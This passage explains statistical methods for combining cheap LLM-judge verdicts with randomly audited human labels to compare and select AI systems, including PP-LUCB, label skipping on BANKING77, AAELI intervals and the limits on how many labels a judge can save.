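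For the correction to work, the developer has to set and record the audit probability before seeing the human verdict, then let a random draw decide whether the audit takes place. The probability can depend on anything already known, including the judge's verdict and all earlier audits. It must never be zero, because people might disagree with the judge in the cases that nobody checks. Ao and colleagues therefore set a minimum audit probability that applies to every case.

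### When the correction is worse than ignoring the judge

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The developer in the example could have ignored the judge and collected 265 human verdicts on random duels. The table compares the 95 per cent margins of error.

| Use of about 265 human verdicts | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| People alone, random duels | 0.059 |
| Correction, audits at 10% and 40% | 0.065 |
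| Correction, audits at 26.5% throughout | 0.062 |
| Fitted correction, audits at 26.5% throughout | 0.053 |

The simple correction is worse than using no judge. This judge disagrees with people in 27 per cent of duels, and each disagreement an audit finds changes the estimate a lot. Auditing verdicts for B four times as often as verdicts for A was also a bad choice, because it gave the few audits of verdicts for A too much weight.

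The fitted correction, which Ao and colleagues also allow, replaces the judge's verdict with a prediction of the human one. In earlier audits, people preferred A in 87 per cent of the duels the judge gave to A and in 38 per cent of those it gave to B, so the formula uses 0.87 and 0.38 in place of 1 and 0. This lowers the margin of error to 0.053. Reaching that margin without the judge would take about 320 human verdicts, so the judge saves about a sixth of the human labels, even though it picks the wrong winner.

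### How the algorithm chooses arms, buys audits and stops

Ao and colleagues build the correction into a best-arm algorithm called PP-LUCB, short for prediction-powered lower and upper confidence bound. It works with judge scores, and its main steps are as follows:

1. Run every arm once, record the judge's score, and audit with the minimum probability.
2. Compute each arm's corrected average and an interval around it. The interval allows for uncertainty both in the judge's average and in the gap between judge and people.
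3. Take the arm with the highest corrected average as the leader. The challenger is the other arm whose interval reaches highest.
4. Run both on fresh cases. After seeing each case and the judge's score, set the chance of an audit and draw at random whether to buy one.
5. In rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, run every arm as well, so that none is forgotten.
6. Stop when the bottom of the leader's interval is above the top of every other interval.

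If there is a single best arm, the algorithm eventually stops and returns it with at least the chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, however biased the judge is. The guarantee also holds when human verdicts are delayed, although an audit can't help the learner stop until its verdict arrives.

The intervals are so conservative, however, that the algorithm can take a very long time to stop. In a simulation with four arms and a floor of 5 per cent, none of 1,000 runs had stopped by round 2,000. The average interval was still about 11 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. The recommended arms were by then only 0.013 worse than the best arm on average, but the algorithm couldn't certify them.

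The width formula explains this, because it assumes that every correction could be as large as the smallest audit probability permits, even if the actual gaps are small. If that probability is p, the interval needs about 4/p² times as many cases as the same kind of interval built from human scores alone. For p = 0.05, that is 1,600 times as many cases and, since the algorithm audits at least one case in 20, at least 80 times as many human labels. A developer who wants this guarantee would do better to have people score everything. Intervals based on the observed variation would be narrower, and the judge can save labels only if the intervals shrink when it is accurate.

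Ao and colleagues report much better results in a March 2026 version of the study, where PP-LUCB found the best support-ticket system in all 40 trials and cut audit costs by about 90 per cent. Forty successes in 40 trials are compatible with a true success rate of 93 per cent. In synthetic tests, concentrating audits where the judge was least reliable cut total cost by about half compared with auditing evenly. The main text of the November version doesn't repeat these figures, and its own large saving comes from a different method.

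### One human label for several arms

That method uses labels that apply to several arms at once. In BANKING77, a collection of customers' questions to a bank, each question has one correct category out of 77. Ao and colleagues had two language models, each with two prompts, classify 385 questions. Knowing the correct category for a question shows which of the four model-prompt combinations classified it correctly.

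All four systems gave the same answer to 338 of the questions, so those questions can't show which system is better, whatever the correct category is. Only the remaining 47 need labels. The table shows the average cost of finding a system within one percentage point of the best. A label costs one unit, and each total includes 15.4 units for generating the answers.

| Questions chosen for labelling | Labels | Total cost |
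|---|---|---|
| At random from all 385 | 222 | 237 |
| At random from the 47 with different answers | 28 | 43 |
| Chosen adaptively, using earlier labels | 24 | 39 |

Skipping the unanimous questions saved 82 per cent of the total cost, and the adaptive choice saved 9 per cent of the rest. Most of the saving therefore came from checking whether the answers differed, which requires no judgment of quality. A loop that compares prompts on multiple-choice tasks could use the same check, as long as only the final answer matters. The check wouldn't help with essays or summaries, because two of them are almost never identical.

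A more general algorithm decides which arms to run on the same case and, after seeing their outputs, whether to buy a label. In a simulation with three arms, it cost 4,585 units on average, compared with 5,145 when each label could score only one arm. When the arms tended to succeed on the same cases, it cost 2,287 units, compared with 5,176. But the algorithm needs a list of candidate probability models that includes the true one. In one test, the true success probabilities differed from the list by only 0.025, and the algorithm chose the wrong arm in 433 of 1,000 runs, when the permitted limit was 50. A version without such a list chose the wrong arm once in 90,000 runs, but it bought a label in every round.

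### Human preferences for pairs

The savings were much smaller when each human label was a preference between two answers. Ao and colleagues used 2,039 human verdicts from MT-Bench on six language models to look for one whose average win rate was within 0.05 of the best. The verdicts already existed, and each method revealed them in a different order.

| Method of choosing the next verdict | Human verdicts | Total cost |
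|---|---|---|
| Largest expected narrowing of an undecided comparison | 1,133 | 1,133 |
| The same, with judge scores | 1,087 | 1,098 |
| Where people and judge differ most unpredictably | 1,527 | 1,539 |

Using the judge's scores reduced the number of human verdicts needed by 3 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1 to 5 per cent. The third method also used the scores, but it needed 35 per cent more human verdicts than the first, which used no judge. The third method placed audits where they would most improve the estimates, even when those estimates no longer affected the choice. A developer should therefore first direct human verdicts to the comparisons that are still undecided, and only then consider where the judge is unreliable.

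### Checking the result after every label

A developer who buys labels one at a time will want to check the result after each one and stop when it is precise enough. An ordinary 95 per cent interval's error rate applies to only a single check, and over many checks the chance that at least one interval misses the truth rises well above 5 per cent. PP-LUCB's intervals hold at all times simultaneously, but with the drawback described above.

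*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) obtains narrower intervals with the same property. Its method, AAELI, estimates a single average, such as how often a judge agrees with people, and doesn't choose between arms. It predicts each human label from the outputs of several cheap judges and weights the audited cases by the inverse of their audit probability. It also learns from past audits how much to rely on the predictions. The guarantee comes from the random audits, so it holds even if all the judges share a bias.

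AAELI makes the chance of an audit proportional to how unpredictable the human label is, given everything already known about the case. In a simulation, this needed 10 per cent fewer labels than auditing evenly. Auditing where the judges were undecided did no better than auditing evenly, and auditing where they disagreed with each other did markedly worse. Judges can disagree about a case on which people's answer is predictable, and they can be unanimous where people are split. (In BANKING77, by contrast, it was the systems under test that disagreed, and that does show where a label can affect the choice.)

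The team also tested AAELI on Chatbot Arena, using three cheap judges to estimate how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with human choices. The true rate was about 62 per cent. AAELI needed about 870 human labels for an interval 0.10 wide, while the next best method that used the judges needed about 1,100. An ordinary interval of that width, checked only once, would need about 360 random human labels and no judge. Most of the labels AAELI used in this test therefore seem to be needed only to let the developer stop at any time, and a developer who can fix the number of labels in advance may not need the method.

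The benefit of the judges is easier to see when the number of cases is fixed. In the simulation with 10,000 cases and about 2,000 human labels, AAELI's ordinary interval was 0.034 wide. Matching that width with human labels alone would take about 3,300, so the judges and the other known features of each case reduced the number of human labels needed by roughly 40 per cent.

### Using the judge's two error rates

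Another correction estimates how often the judge recognises each kind of win. Let r be the share of people's wins for A that the judge also gives to A, and s the corresponding share for B. If people prefer A in a share θ of duels, the judge gives A a share

θr + (1 − θ)(1 − s)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (judge's share for A + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, r is 0.65, s is 0.85 and the judge's share for A is 0.45. The formula gives 0.30/0.50, or 0.60, which is correct.

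The weakness of this correction is that r and s come from a limited number of human labels, and dividing by r + s − 1 magnifies their errors. With 265 random audits and unlimited judge verdicts, its margin of error is about 0.10, compared with 0.059 for the human verdicts alone. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of win, it has to be right in about 86 per cent of duels between A and B before the correction is more precise than the human verdicts alone. The required accuracy rises when one arm wins most of the duels, reaching about 89 per cent at a true win rate of 0.8.

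The fitted correction is the better choice when the human labels come from a random sample of the current duels. The two error rates, r and s, become useful when the labels come from older duels in which A won more or less often, because they may stay the same, while the 87 and 38 per cent in the fitted correction depend on how often A wins.

They may not carry over to other arms, however. Suppose the developer measures the judge on other pairs and finds it right 75 per cent of the time, whichever arm people prefer. Putting 0.75 for both r and s into the formula gives A a win rate of 0.40, so B still looks better, because an average error rate can't correct for mistakes specific to one arm.

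### Sharing a correction across arms

Correcting each pair separately takes many labels when there are many arms. If the same preference explains most of the judge's mistakes, a few labels can correct all the pairs at once. Suppose the judge overrates every elaborate arm by the same amount c. Human verdicts on any closely matched pair of one elaborate and one plain arm then help estimate c. About 60 verdicts are enough to estimate it with a margin of 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, whether there are five arms or fifty.

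DIAL also shares information this way, because its human labels adjust the preferences its judges have in common. This goes further than the trusted-label gate, which only decides whether to apply a correction. As with a panel of judges, pooling should help most when the judges' biases differ, leaving less to correct with human labels.

The shared correction may have the wrong form. If the judge overrates one elaborate arm by 2 and the others not at all, subtracting an average c leaves that arm overrated and makes the others underrated. More labels would make the average more precise but wouldn't remove this error. Inverse-probability weighting doesn't assume that the arms share a bias, so a developer could use a shared correction to narrow the field and then use the weighting to correct the last few pairs individually.

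### The limit of twice the data

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, study how to estimate a model's accuracy using a judge's answers in place of most of the correct ones. They find that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

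When the judge and the model give different answers to a yes-or-no question, for example, one of them is wrong. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, the judge is wrong in at least half of these cases. Its verdict that the model is wrong is then no more reliable than a coin toss, so people have to settle the disagreement.

More generally, if ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, unlimited judge verdicts reduce the number of human labels needed on randomly chosen items to 1 − ρ² times the number needed without a judge. The table applies this to a model that answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. It gives the factor by which the judge reduces the number of labels the developer needs if the judge and model make mistakes independently, and if the judge is right whenever the model is wrong.

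| Judge's accuracy | Independent mistakes | Judge right whenever model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 16.5 | 16.8 |

The limit therefore no longer applies when the judge is clearly stronger than the model. A judge with 95 per cent accuracy reduces the number of human labels needed to about a quarter. This is realistic for a company that uses a frontier model to check a small, cheap model's answers to questions that have correct answers.

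A stronger model isn't necessarily a more accurate judge of preferences, because accuracy is measured against what people choose. If both arms win equally often and the judge's mistakes are symmetric, the correlation ρ between its labels and human labels equals Cohen's κ, so the share of human labels saved is κ². Under these conditions, GPT-4's 85 per cent agreement with experts on MT-Bench gives a κ of 0.7 and would save about half the labels. The best judge of counterspeech, with a κ of 0.25, would save 6 per cent.

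Disagreement among people also limits how many human labels any judge can save. The MT-Bench experts agreed with each other on 81 per cent of pairs without ties. Even a judge that predicted exactly what share of experts preferred each answer could explain only 2 × 0.81 − 1, or 62 per cent, of the variation in single verdicts, so it would save at most 62 per cent of the labels.

These limits apply to estimating an average from randomly chosen cases. They don't conflict with the eightfold reduction in labels on BANKING77, where the method skipped questions that couldn't affect the choice. A learner that stops testing bad arms needs fewer human verdicts for a similar reason, even without a judge.

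The judge's advantage can also shrink during a run. A loop that rewrites its best candidates may begin with answers much worse than the judge could write and end with answers as good as the judge's own. The judge then makes more mistakes on the pairs that remain, and each audit corrects a smaller share of them. A developer who measures κ only on the first generation will therefore collect too few human labels for the last one.
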